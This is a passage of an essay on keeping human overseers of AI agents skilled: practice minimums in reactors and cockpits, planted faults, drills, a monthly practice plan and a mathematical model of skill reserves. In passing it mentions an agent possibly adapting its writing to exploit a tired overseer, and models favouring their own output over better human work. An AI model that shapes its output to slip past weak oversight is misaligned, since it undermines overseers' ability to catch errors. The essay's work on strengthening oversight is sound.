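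They also argue that managers like employees who cope with missing supplies without bothering anyone, but that hospitals learn more from a "noisy complainer" who fixes the immediate problem and then tells both the manager and the supply department. A small team can encourage this kind of reporting with little effort. Once a week, each overseer could describe one thing they did that isn't in the runbook, with the team leader going first. The team then decides whether to add it to the runbook, fix the underlying fault or stop doing it, and sets a date for someone to report back.

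Anonymous reports won't help much in a team of four, because everyone will know who wrote them. People will judge whether it's safe to speak by what happens to the first person who admits to something embarrassing. Koppel and colleagues found no malice behind any of the workarounds they identified, and recommend coaching staff who don't follow the rules rather than punishing them. They also say that following a policy should almost always be easier than working around it. A team could reasonably promise not to punish anyone for a workaround they disclose, unless they keep using it after the team has agreed to stop.

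Standing permissions need their own list because people forget granting them. For each permission, the team can record who granted it, why, what it covers and when it expires. If someone asks to renew the same permission three times, the approval procedure probably needs changing.

Software can help find workarounds that people no longer notice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times are falling while approval rates stay the same, which may mean that people have stopped reading. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to produce good numbers. An overseer who knows that reviews are timed can leave the window open longer. It is safer to look at figures for the whole team and treat shorter review times as a fault in the procedure, such as too many trivial requests.

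Some conversations between overseers should stay private, as the Xerox technicians' radio calls did, so that overseers can say when they don't understand what an agent has done. The team leader needs to know which procedures have failed, but can learn that from the weekly meeting without reading the chat.

If the meetings work, staff will report more problems at first, and a manager who takes this as a sign that the team is getting worse will soon stop hearing about them. Tucker and Edmondson point out that when managers hear nothing about failures, it is more likely that they aren't present or receptive enough for staff to tell them than that nothing is failing.

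## How do organisations keep diagnostic skill alive when faults are rare?

A team that hears about every failure may still get too little practice at diagnosis, because good AI agents rarely fail. Nuclear plants and airlines have had this problem for decades. Their automation works nearly all the time, and an operator or pilot who hasn't faced a serious fault for years may have only minutes to deal with the next one. Regulators in both industries therefore require them to practise. Other organisations use simulators, introduce artificial faults, or give colleagues more chances to talk.

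### Minimum practice in reactors and cockpits

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, an operator at a US nuclear power plant has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under another operator's direction before they can resume the role, and those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures.

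An operator could meet this minimum with seven uneventful shifts. Those shifts help with the out-of-the-loop problem, because the operator knows how the plant has been running lately, but they give no practice with faults. The regulations therefore also list events that operators have to practise. The yearly events include a coolant leak, a loss of electrical power and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. Those practised every two years include a failed nuclear instrument and a malfunction in an automatic system that affects the reaction. Operators can do most of this practice on a simulator. If the regulator approves, a plant can replace the list with a programme based on its own analysis of the job. Operators also sit written examinations and take an annual operating test, and the results determine what retraining they need.

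The minimum for airline pilots is much lower. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days, in the type of aircraft they fly or a good enough simulator. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, relief pilots on international flights routinely use a simulator to meet the rule, and many domestic pilots had to during the pandemic.

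Pilots who miss the minimum have to make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision. One takeoff includes a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing uses the lowest instrument approach limits the airline is allowed. A team could similarly give an overseer returning from long leave a few days of supervised work and a practice fault before they cover an area alone.

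Neither rule is based on a trial showing how much skill it preserves. The best support is the finding that recent practice predicts how well pilots fly by hand, but this doesn't show that three landings or seven shifts is the right number.

A stronger argument for having some minimum is that retraining takes time. Gan and Gan give an example in which new training takes four periods to have any effect and people lose 10% of their skill in each period. A team in that position has to start with about 37% more skill than it needs, or it will fall below the required level before the training helps. Retraining people only once a problem appears doesn't improve the decisions they make before the training takes effect.

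### When regulators only encourage practice

The landing rule doesn't specify how much of a flight the pilot has to fly by hand. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied largely on encouragement for that. Its safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate. Later that year, the FAA published a rule that added manual skills, such as coping with unreliable airspeed readings, to simulator training, but it gave airlines until 2019 to comply.

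The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) describes airline practice three years after the alert. Auditors visited nine US air carriers, chosen at random from 81. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

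FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to check the figure against. They also hadn't determined whether manual flying had increased since the alert, so it is unclear whether airlines acted on it.

Proficiency checks didn't establish how well pilots could fly without the autopilot either. A pilot who conducted the checks for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the risk of making an error while being graded. A check like that shows how well the pilot and the autopilot fly together. Similarly, a team would learn little about its overseers' own skill if it tested them with an AI agent available.

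The auditors also worried about monitoring, which is closer to what overseers of AI agents do. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned it, and FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for the standard things pilots say aloud. Industry experts suggested measuring whether pilots detect changes to the autopilot's settings. The FAA agreed to define monitoring duties more clearly, but wouldn't base training on such measurements.

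Regulators have continued to encourage manual flying. In a second alert, the FAA said airlines' policies should encourage it and let crews judge when it was suitable (Werfelman, 2017, *Maintaining Manual Skills*). EASA, the European aviation regulator, makes recommendations in a revised bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), but airlines don't have to follow them.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter about who may oversee an AI system, but it has a similar gap. As Gan and Gan summarise it, Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once the AI system does the routine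 work, or how to check that they could manage without it. An organisation could appoint an expert, never test that person again, and still believe it was complying.

These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so they don't cover many of the teams that oversee coding agents. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so a company should check which date now applies to its system.

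### Simulated faults

A simulator lets people practise diagnosing faults they may never meet at work, without their mistakes hurting anyone. It works best with deliberate practice, in which the learner repeats a particular skill, gets feedback on each attempt, and works on whatever went wrong. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues, who found that medical simulation with deliberate practice gave better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. This is probably partly because trainees on a ward see whichever patients arrive, while an instructor with a simulator can repeat the same problem until the trainee gets it right.

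This is good evidence for practising a known skill, but weaker evidence that simulation produces good diagnosticians, because someone rehearsing a named skill already knows what kind of problem to expect. The FAA's auditors describe a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events both in the predictable form that airlines use for training and in less predictable conditions that were more like a real flight. The study found that what pilots learn in training may not carry over well to real flights. It recommended turning off the automation during training so that pilots would learn to identify a problem without an alert.

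A drill for overseers should therefore start with a symptom. An invitation to a "credit-note drill" gives away part of the diagnosis. Participants will learn more if someone from finance tells them that a supplier's total looks too high, as would happen on a working day.

Reactor simulators are expensive because they have to match the plant's control room closely. A software team can often copy its data and run the same agent on the copy for very little money. The copy lacks everything around the system, such as a supplier waiting for payment or a colleague in finance who remembers something similar happening last spring. Someone playing those people can supply some of this.

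The larger burden is the time needed to devise good scenarios. Bird (2026), in *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?*, points out that real software incidents don't repeat as neatly as an engine failure, and that a system can fail in different ways whenever an agent gains new abilities. He suggests rehearsing with a company's own past incidents. That is a sensible place to start, but people who remember an incident will recall the answer instead of diagnosing the fault. The team can prevent this by changing a detail so that the symptom is the same but the original fix doesn't work.

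### Planted faults

People in a drill know that something is wrong, but on an ordinary day they have to notice it first, which is harder when faults are rare. In experiments on visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when few of the images contain one. After hundreds of harmless bags, an airport screener gets used to clearing them and needs stronger evidence to stop one. The screener can still recognise a gun, so another lesson on what guns look like wouldn't help much.

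Airport security services use threat image projection to keep screeners practised at spotting weapons, which passengers rarely carry. Software adds an artificial image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. Screeners therefore see weapons far more often than they otherwise would, and managers get a record of how many test images each screener catches. However, screeners may learn to recognise the artificial images, and nobody knows how many real weapons get through, so a better score doesn't prove that a screener is missing fewer real weapons.

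Gan and Gan calculate how much a person's readiness to raise an alarm can matter. They model an organisation that has let its staff's skill decline because its automated checker is so good. When the checker fails, staff who wrongly flag 5% of sound work catch 21.5% of the errors. If they are willing to flag 20% of sound work, they catch 50.6% with the same skill. These figures come from a model, and someone would have to investigate four times as many false alarms. Still, they suggest that a team leader can use a simple emergency measure when the usual checks are down, which is to tell overseers to query anything they are slightly unsure about.

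Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors, which they call canaries, in AI agents' output. If an overseer misses one, the organisation might give that person a break, a different task or more training. The organisation can also test the agent by asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it reports that it can't. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command also used a planted fault, and it revealed a decline in attention that a count of approvals would not have shown.

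A small team probably can't plant enough errors to change anyone's habits. An airport screener looks at a great many bags in a shift, but an overseer may review only ten pieces of work a day, and planting errors in one in ten of them would be a great nuisance. One or two planted errors a month can still be useful as a check, and they also give practice in diagnosis if the overseer has to explain what caused each error rather than just spot it.

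Planting errors is also risky. A duplicate invoice planted as a test could lead to a real payment, so the team should plant errors only in copies that can't reach a live system, and one person should keep a list of them and remove them afterwards. Overseers should know the team does this, though not when. If they discover it by accident, they may reasonably conclude their manager is trying to catch them out.

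### Talk among people who work alone

Orr's technicians told one another about the faults they came across, so each knew about far more failures than they had repaired. *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992) describes a Xerox trial in Colorado of two-way radios, which let technicians do this while working far apart. The trial began with 21 technicians in a district of about 240. Some in rural areas looked after 30 to 40 types of machine, with only one or two examples of some types. They had few chances to learn any one type well, much like an overseer in a small team who covers several unrelated jobs.

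When Orr first mentioned the radios, the technicians thought of using them as telephones, so that they could stop borrowing customers' phones. They saw the value of talking to colleagues only when he suggested it. The planners chose a system that had no central dispatcher and charged a flat fee, so long conversations cost nothing extra. By the end, some technicians said the radios had greatly changed how they worked, and some offered to buy theirs to be sure of keeping them.

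Brand recounts that Xerox headquarters wanted savings in dollars, which the radio trial couldn't demonstrate, although technicians said it improved diagnosis and training. Orr and Crowfoot write that they had no formal results because they couldn't measure the radios' effect with the tools available. Xerox recorded how many calls technicians took, how long they needed and which parts they used. If a technician heard about a strange fault on the drive home and recognised it a year later, the records would show only one short call.

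The trial is good evidence that technicians valued the radios but weak evidence that they became better at diagnosis. Xerox reasonably wanted more than testimonials, but it treated a benefit it hadn't measured as no benefit. At their first meeting, the planners had worried that if the radios made work more efficient, the company would increase the workload. They resolved to let the technicians keep any time saved, but Xerox headquarters later proposed employing fewer technicians. A team that wants to protect time for talk should probably write down beforehand what it hopes to gain, such as a second person who can diagnose faults in each area, and later check whether it gained this.

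### On-call engineers

On-call software engineers take turns responding when a company's systems fail. They are the closest present case to overseers of AI agents, and in some companies they are the same people. AI tools now investigate many of the simpler incidents. Bird, who works for PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, writes that engineers will have fewer incidents but will lose the "easy" ones that teach them how to resolve incidents and keep them familiar with the system.

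Great Circle, an incident-management consultancy, illustrates the problem with an auto-scaler, software that adds servers when demand rises. It usually works so well that engineers stop thinking about it. But it can start so many servers at once that their requests overwhelm the database. The new servers fail before they are ready, the auto-scaler tries again, and the database cannot recover. To break this cycle, engineers have to understand how scaling affects the database, which they may not have thought about for months.

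AI could also increase the number of incidents. In a discussion reported in InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, participants from Uptime Labs, Chime and Rootly treated the number of incidents as depending on how many changes a company makes and how likely each is to cause a failure. If agents raise a company's output from 1,000 changes a month to 3,000 and halve the share that cause an incident from 1% to 0.5%, incidents still rise from 10 to 15 a month. If AI tools resolve 12 of those, engineers are left with three, mostly difficult ones.

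The proposed remedies are fairly similar. InfoQ lists game days, in which a team rehearses a failure at a set time, and chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds. Great Circle recommends deploying software by hand when little could go wrong, and holding a tabletop exercise in which people talk through an incident as if the AI tools were down. Bird suggests that a team make an honest list of which parts of its incident response it could still do without its tools. That would take an hour or so and is worth doing first, though people's estimates of their skill are often wrong.

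In the conference talk *The Ironies of AI²*, J. Paul Reed (2026), who manages incident operations at Chime, discussed how automation and AI affect engineers during serious incidents. InfoQ also mentions research Reed has discussed, in which people were substantially better at diagnosis when an AI system's recommendation was correct, but could do much worse than people with no AI when it was wrong. A team that only rehearses losing its AI tools is therefore preparing for the easier problem. In some drills, the agent should be available but confidently recommend the wrong diagnosis.

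Most of the people recommending drills have something to sell. Great Circle's author offers consulting and is writing a book on incident management. Uptime Labs builds tools for this kind of training. PagerDuty sells an AI agent intended to resolve incidents before anyone is woken, which removes the easy practice. It also promotes its incident reviews as the beginning of a flight simulator. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and Bainbridge made much the same one about process plants in 1983. But none of these companies presents a comparison of engineers who did drills with similar engineers who didn't. Until someone does, a team has good reason to start with exercises it can build itself.

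### An inventory of measures

Mitchell and colleagues have sorted many of these ideas, and others, into six groups in an inventory for people who build or use AI agents. The last column of the table gives a judgement on whether each group would help overseers practise diagnosis, which is only one of the inventory's aims.

| Group | Examples | Would it give practice at diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording your own view before seeing the agent's; answering "what evidence would change your mind?" | Yes, if the overseer has to propose a cause |
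| Decision design | Asking for approval only where judgement matters; reviewing related changes together | No, but it leaves more attention for diagnosis |
| Behavioural monitoring | Planting errors; re-examining past decisions | Only if the overseer has to explain what went wrong |
| Training and exercises | Regularly doing the work without AI; learning which errors to expect | Yes |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks; moving people between assisted and unassisted work | Yes, during the unassisted work |
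| Role design | Choosing overseers who know the work; dropping targets for volume | No, but it removes some reasons to rush |

Only two of the measures are new proposals, and both involve monitoring. One tracks whether an overseer asks for more information when the stakes rise, because a reviewer who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. The other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires, which could mean the agent is adapting to weak oversight. Mitchell and colleagues present no test of either.

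The other measures come from earlier work, but they may not all have been tested. Researchers have tested making people commit to a decision before they see an AI system's advice, and some early evidence suggests that people like systems less when those systems reduce over-reliance. Tracking how often overseers disagree with an agent is based on studies that measured how clinicians respond to repeated computer alerts. These studies concern reliance and fatigue, so they can't show whether a measure keeps someone good at diagnosis for years. The inventory doesn't separate tested measures from recommended ones, and it calls for more research to evaluate the measures.

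They recommend combining several measures, and note that breaks, rotations and planted errors still work when an overseer is too tired to judge well. That is a good reason to schedule practice, since an overseer who has to decide each week whether they need it will usually decide that they are too busy.

Some of the measures suit large organisations better. Mitchell and colleagues want an agent's overseer to be someone who doesn't benefit when the agent's work is approved. A team of four people with the same deadline may have no such person.

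### A month's practice for a team of four

A small team can combine the most promising methods in about 50 hours a month. The plan below assumes that each overseer works 160 hours a month and mostly looks after one area alone.

| Activity | Time for each person | Team total |
|---|---|---|
| Two faults diagnosed without AI, 90 minutes each | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| One drill | 2 hours, plus 2 hours' preparation for whoever runs it | 10 hours |
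| Four case discussions, 30 minutes each | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Half a day in a colleague's area | 4 hours learning and 1 hour helping a colleague | 20 hours |
| Total | 12 hours, or 14 for whoever runs the drill | 50 hours |

Each overseer picks one fault to work on unaided in the first week and another in the third. These can be live faults that aren't urgent, or copies of ones that an agent has already repaired. The overseer works as the trainee did on the credit note, writing down a prediction before looking at the evidence. After 90 minutes they stop and read the agent's account, even if they haven't found the cause.

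The drill takes place in the second week. The person running it takes an old fault, changes a detail, and plays the colleague who reports the symptom. The other three work alone for the first 20 minutes, so that the quickest doesn't do all the thinking, and then pool their findings. They have 75 minutes in total for the diagnosis and 45 to discuss it. In one month the AI tools are unavailable, and in the next an agent offers a plausible but wrong explanation. The four should take turns preparing the drill, because whoever prepares it already knows the answer.

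At each weekly discussion, one overseer describes a recent fault but stops before revealing the cause. The others say what they would check next and why. This makes the listeners work through the diagnosis themselves, and it recovers some of what the Xerox technicians got from working on a copier together. A fault that nobody managed to explain is a good choice, because people tend to tell stories about the ones they solved.

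In the fourth week, each overseer spends half a day running a colleague's area, and the colleague sets aside an hour to answer questions. They should keep the same pairing for at least three months, because 12 hours in one area might be enough to learn its common faults and whom to ask about the rest. Switching areas every month would give them only a brief look at each. If each person learns a different colleague's area, a second person will know something about each area when somebody leaves.

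No study has established how many hours overseers need, so these figures are only a starting point. The team should adjust them if tests show that people are getting better or worse. If the team can spare only about half that time, it could keep the unaided faults and the weekly discussions and hold a drill once a quarter, which averages about 23 hours a month. But if only one person understands something important, the half-days in that person's area should come first.

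Fifty hours is about 8% of the team's time. The added time is somewhat less, because the live faults needed fixing anyway and the half-days include ordinary oversight. But an overseer whose agents already take up the whole day can't free up 12 hours a month by working a little faster. A team running 12 agents would probably have to switch one off.

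## How much human skill is worth keeping, and how can a small team measure it?

Fifty hours of practice a month makes sense only if the team will need the skill it preserves. Some people expect human checking to become unnecessary as AI agents improve or check one another's work. Others want organisations to keep a reserve of human skill for when automation fails. There is also a case for letting people's task skills fade and training them in how agents behave instead.

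### Will anyone still need to check?

The case for doing without human checkers rests mainly on how fast AI is improving. The World Economic Forum article *The oversight paradox* favours keeping people in practice, but it cites scores on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, that show this improvement. Human experts get about 65% right. The strongest model scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%.

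Progress on paid work is also fast, though from a low base. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or videos, to a standard a paying client would accept. The best agent managed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 has since managed 15.8%. AI also helps build its own successors. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, called this a major factor in its growing capabilities.

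For some tasks, such as formal proofs, people already have little checking to do. But in open-ended research, a person has to either trust the agent or oversee its work laboriously, as pointed out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and agents should hand work to one another.

Current models fall short on work of that kind. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that staff do at Epoch AI, a research group. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for plans to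 leave the final check to AI.

Epoch is one small organisation, and its results may not hold for long. Weeks earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a score of 65% for the leading models of the time. If the two sets of scores are comparable, the best average has since risen by 17 points.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and that people remained involved as AI automated parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is compatible with Kavukcuoglu's remark, since AI can speed up a laboratory while people direct it. But the figure doesn't show how often those people caught a mistake. Someone who only chose which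 feature to build might count as steering, so the figure is stronger evidence that people are still involved than that their checking skills are still needed.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) accept that a machine that doesn't get tired or distracted may sometimes be the better overseer. But they argue that people can respond to a situation in ways that no rule book captures, and that if anyone could codify this ability, someone would probably have built it into the machines. They infer from the lack of rules that machines can't do it. That seems too quick, because AI models learn from examples and already do many things nobody has written rules for.

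Their point about responsibility is stronger, since a person, unlike a machine, can answer for a bad decision. But Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting someone in the process just to take the blame for outcomes they can't control. Responsibility is a reason to keep a person involved only if that person can judge the work.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the claim that better-aligned AI will make oversight obsolete by arguing that it relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that different users can want conflicting things from the same system. The second argument will probably stay valid longer. A better model may import every invoice correctly, but someone still has to decide whether the finance department would rather have late invoices or duplicate ones.

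Human checking is therefore still useful for open-ended work, but a team shouldn't assume it will still be useful for every task a year from now. It should decide separately whether each skill is worth keeping, and review those decisions when it changes models.

### Knowing the task or knowing the agent

Managers often supervise specialists whose jobs they couldn't do, relying on a sense of when each one is likely to go wrong. Overseers might supervise agents the same way. Wood and Rebera think people with good judgement can responsibly use systems they don't fully understand, provided they know enough about how the systems behave. This knowledge clearly helps, since the developer who had noticed agents doing unrequested things after half an hour knew when to start checking for them.

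It also goes out of date when developers replace or retrain the model, and the remaining weaknesses are getting harder to teach. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the newest model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but the gaps are harder to describe because they no longer appear mainly as simple errors or made-up facts. It is easier to warn a new overseer that an agent invents references than to warn them about a weakness that an experienced user struggles to put into words.

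One of Wood and Rebera's own examples depends on knowing the task. A security system flags an unarmed person as a threat, but the human operator reviews the footage, sees no weapon, and takes no action. The operator needed to be able to recognise a weapon, but didn't need to know why the system had made the mistake. Similarly, Ryo's check on the fruit-fly data worked because he knew how flies walk.

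Overseers use knowledge of an agent mostly to decide where to look, and knowledge of the task to judge whether what they find is wrong. A team needs some of both, but if time is short, learning the task is probably more useful because the task changes more slowly than the agent.

### How a better checker leaves a weaker reserve

The argument for a reserve goes back to Bainbridge, and Gan and Gan's model makes it precise. In it, people and an automated checker look for the same kind of error. Each supplies some evidence, so each can partly make up for the other. A stronger checker leaves fewer errors for skilled people to catch.

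Keeping people skilled is expensive, partly because they have to practise on work that automation would do faster. An organisation that minimises its total costs, including the harm from missed errors, therefore keeps less skill as its checker improves, even if it bears all the harm itself.

Gan and Gan illustrate this with three organisations that differ only in how good their checkers are. In each, the checker works for a long time and then fails. The periods have no fixed length, so they could be weeks or months.

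| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, staff at the first failure catch only slightly more than the 12.6% of errors that people with no specialised training would catch. The organisation starts retraining staff immediately, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

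This organisation isn't making a mistake by its own standard, because over a long run that includes checker failures, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the organisation with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. But when their checkers are down, it misses 41.3% and the other misses 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed error can do.

### The mathematics

Gan and Gan measure how well people can tell faulty work from sound work with a number called d′ (pronounced "d prime"). Someone who is guessing has a d′ of zero. Independent sources of evidence add up once d′ is squared, so in the illustration

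d′² = 0.25 + K + G

The 0.25 is what people can detect without specialised training, K is their specialised skill, and G is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when it fails. If the organisation wrongly flags 5% of sound work, it catches this share of errors:

Share caught = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point. A threshold of 1.645 produces a 5% false-alarm rate.

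The organisation with the strongest checker (G = 16) keeps a K of only 0.48. While the checker works, d′² is 16.73 (d′ ≈ 4.09) and the organisation catches 99.3% of errors. When the checker fails, d′² falls to 0.73 (d′ ≈ 0.85) and the organisation catches 21.5%. The organisation with the weakest checker (G = 2.25) keeps a K of 5.12, so it loses much less when its checker fails.

The formula also shows why skill seems less worth paying for. Suppose staff have no specialised skill and the organisation adds one unit. With the weakest checker, this raises the share of errors caught from about 47% to 59%. With the strongest, it raises the share only from 99.1% to 99.4%. Yet if the checker has failed, the same unit raises it from 13% to 30% in either organisation. Gan and Gan state the general condition as

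∂²m / ∂K∂G > 0

where m is the chance of missing an error while the checker works. More skill always lowers m. The inequality means that it lowers m by less when G is higher.

Skill also fades from one period to the next. If the organisation keeps a share q of its current skill K and adds u through practice and training, it will have qK + u next period. It keeps adding skill until one more unit would cost more than the harm it prevents, and it reaches that point sooner with a better checker. The chance that the checker will fail is a reason to add more skill, but in the illustration a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period.

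An organisation can instead set a minimum, such as requiring staff to be able to catch at least half of errors whenever the checker fails. With the strongest checker, this minimum raises costs by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period in the model's units. With the weakest checker, staff already meet the minimum, but costs are 1.835. So in the model, an organisation can use the strongest checker, pay to keep people in practice, and still spend less than half what it would with the weakest. This seems to me the strongest argument for a reserve, though it depends on numbers that Gan and Gan chose for illustration.

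A minimum also avoids having to estimate how often a rare failure will happen. The minimum matters more when other people bear the harm. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears all of the harm catches 50% of errors at the first failure, while one that bears only 30% of the harm keeps less skill and catches 23%.

### A reserve that lasts until help arrives

A minimum has to hold until new training takes effect. Suppose a team needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and starts training people when its checker fails. If that training first counts four periods later, the team has to manage the current period and the next three with the skill it already has. Starting at 1, it would fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left in the last of those periods, it must start with

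1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1 ÷ 0.729 ≈ 1.372

More generally, it needs the required level divided by q^(L−1), where L is the number of periods before new training counts.

The formula for d′ can turn this into a test result. If the team must always catch at least 50% of errors, with 5% false alarms, it has to catch about 60% when the checker fails. If it starts at 50%, it will fall to about 41% by the last period before help arrives.

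The team can start with a smaller reserve if it already has people in training, if a qualified contractor can come sooner, or if checking by hand restores some skill. It may need no reserve if it can stop the agents until the checker works again. Gan and Gan say their model gives no general reason to maximise the human share of the work. A team that imports invoices can often wait a day, so it can focus most of its practice on jobs that can't wait or can't be undone.

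### What the model leaves out

Gan and Gan did not estimate the numbers in the illustration from real organisations. The fall in unaided detection in the Polish colonoscopy study is consistent with the model, but it may have had other causes.

The model assumes that people and the checker supply independent evidence, that someone recognises when the checker has failed, and that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. But one software update could easily both disable the checker and introduce errors, and the reserve that looked cheapest would then be too small.

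The main result holds for any checker if the organisation tolerates false alarms on more than about 2.3% of sound work. With a stricter limit, it still holds if the checker catches at least half of errors without specialised human help, but better evidence from a weaker checker can make human skill more valuable. The result doesn't apply to some tools because they give an expert more to interpret, which increases the value of expertise.

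The model omits several problems that overseers face, including automation bias and losing track of the current situation. It covers noticing an error but not diagnosing it. Its steady loss of 10% a period also poorly describes a team of four, which may lose almost nothing for a year and then lose everything it knows about payments when one person resigns.

### Testing people with planted faults

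A team can measure its reserve of human skill by planting known faults in copies of old work. Suppose an overseer reviews 60 pieces of work without AI, 20 of them with a planted fault, and finds 12 of the faults. The detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from roughly 36% to 81%, so the overseer might miss most faults or only about a fifth of them.

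If four overseers take the test and find 48 of 80 faults between them, the rate is still 60%, but the interval narrows to about 48% to 71%, assuming they are about equally skilled. Their individual scores might instead be 18, 14, 10 and 6. If the person who found six oversees payments alone, the average hides the most important score.

At five minutes per piece of work, the test takes five hours, so a team might run it twice a year. It will reveal a serious gap in skill but not a slow decline. An overseer who finds 12 faults in January and nine in July may just have been unlucky. Gan and Gan calculate that even a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, which can distinguish staff who catch half of errors from staff who catch 90%, would not reliably detect the skill lost in a single period. A small team would have to combine several years of tests to estimate how fast its skill is fading.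 It can more easily estimate how long new training takes to have an effect, based on how long past trainees took to become competent.

The 40 sound pieces of work are there to measure false alarms, because an overseer who flags everything will find every fault. Suppose one overseer finds 12 of the 20 faults and wrongly flags two of the 40 sound pieces, while another finds 16 faults but wrongly flags 16. Gan and Gan's measure allows for this:

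d′ = z(share of faults found) − z(share of sound work flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The cautious overseer scores about 1.9 and the other about 1.1, so the one who found fewer faults is better at telling faulty work from sound work. The other is more willing to raise an alarm, and a manager can change that willingness with an instruction. Adding sound cases makes the measure more precise. In Gan and Gan's example, going from 100 sound cases to 400 cuts the standard error of d′ from 0.25 to 0.16.

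The faults should be new to the people taking the test, and someone else should have confirmed which pieces are faulty. The test pieces should also resemble the work people would face in a real failure. If a checker fails because suppliers have started using an unfamiliar format, a test on the old format will make the team look readier than it is. Even a realistic test covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

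### Shared blind spots

The team should run its automated checker on the same cases. Suppose the checker finds 15 of the 20 faults and the overseer finds 12. If their misses were unrelated, about two faults would escape both, and together they would find about 18. If four escape both, the overseer has found only one of the five faults that the checker missed, and together they have found 16. The overseer's overall score of 60% then overstates how well they catch what the checker misses.

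Five cases are too few to support a conclusion, but the team can keep adding to them. Overlap can come from a shared source as well as from similar reasoning. Gan and Gan point out that a reviewer and a second model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material. Tomašev and colleagues similarly worry that agents' dependence on a few underlying models creates a single point of failure.

Testing the checker separately can also reveal a decline that no one had noticed. If its score falls when the team repeats the test with cases from current work, it may no longer be reliable. The team can then test people working with the checker. If people and the checker do worse together than their separate scores would predict, both may be missing the same faults, or people may be deferring to the checker when it is wrong.

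### Separate scores for noticing and explaining

The 747 pilots nearly always noticed that an instrument was wrong but were less good at working out which one, so a team that tests only detection could miss the most important weakness. To test diagnosis, the examiner can add a second round after the overseer has finished reviewing, revealing all 20 faults and asking what caused each one. A diagnosis score based only on the faults the overseer found would leave out the ones that were hardest for them to see.

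The team shouldn't add an overseer's scores for noticing and explaining faults, because two overseers with the same total can need different help. An overseer who notices 12 faults but can explain 17 once told about them understands the work and needs help with noticing, perhaps through a better display or fewer agents. One who notices 17 but can explain only 12 needs practice at diagnosis.

Diagnosis takes longer to test and is harder to mark. For the invoice with the wrong total, a good answer names the credit note that the agent added instead of subtracting, gives the evidence, and predicts what else would be wrong if the explanation were right. "The import failed" shouldn't count as a diagnosis. The examiner should agree with a colleague beforehand how to mark the answers, and record how long each one took, since a correct diagnosis may come too late to be useful. Fully diagnosing 20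 faults could take days, so the team may prefer to collect this score gradually from its monthly practice.

### When the test becomes a target

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measures are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people treat it as a target. If a manager ties bonuses to the share of planted faults found, overseers may flag anything doubtful, learn the habits of whoever plants the faults, or save their attention for days when they expect a test. The manager, who also wants good results, may plant easier faults.

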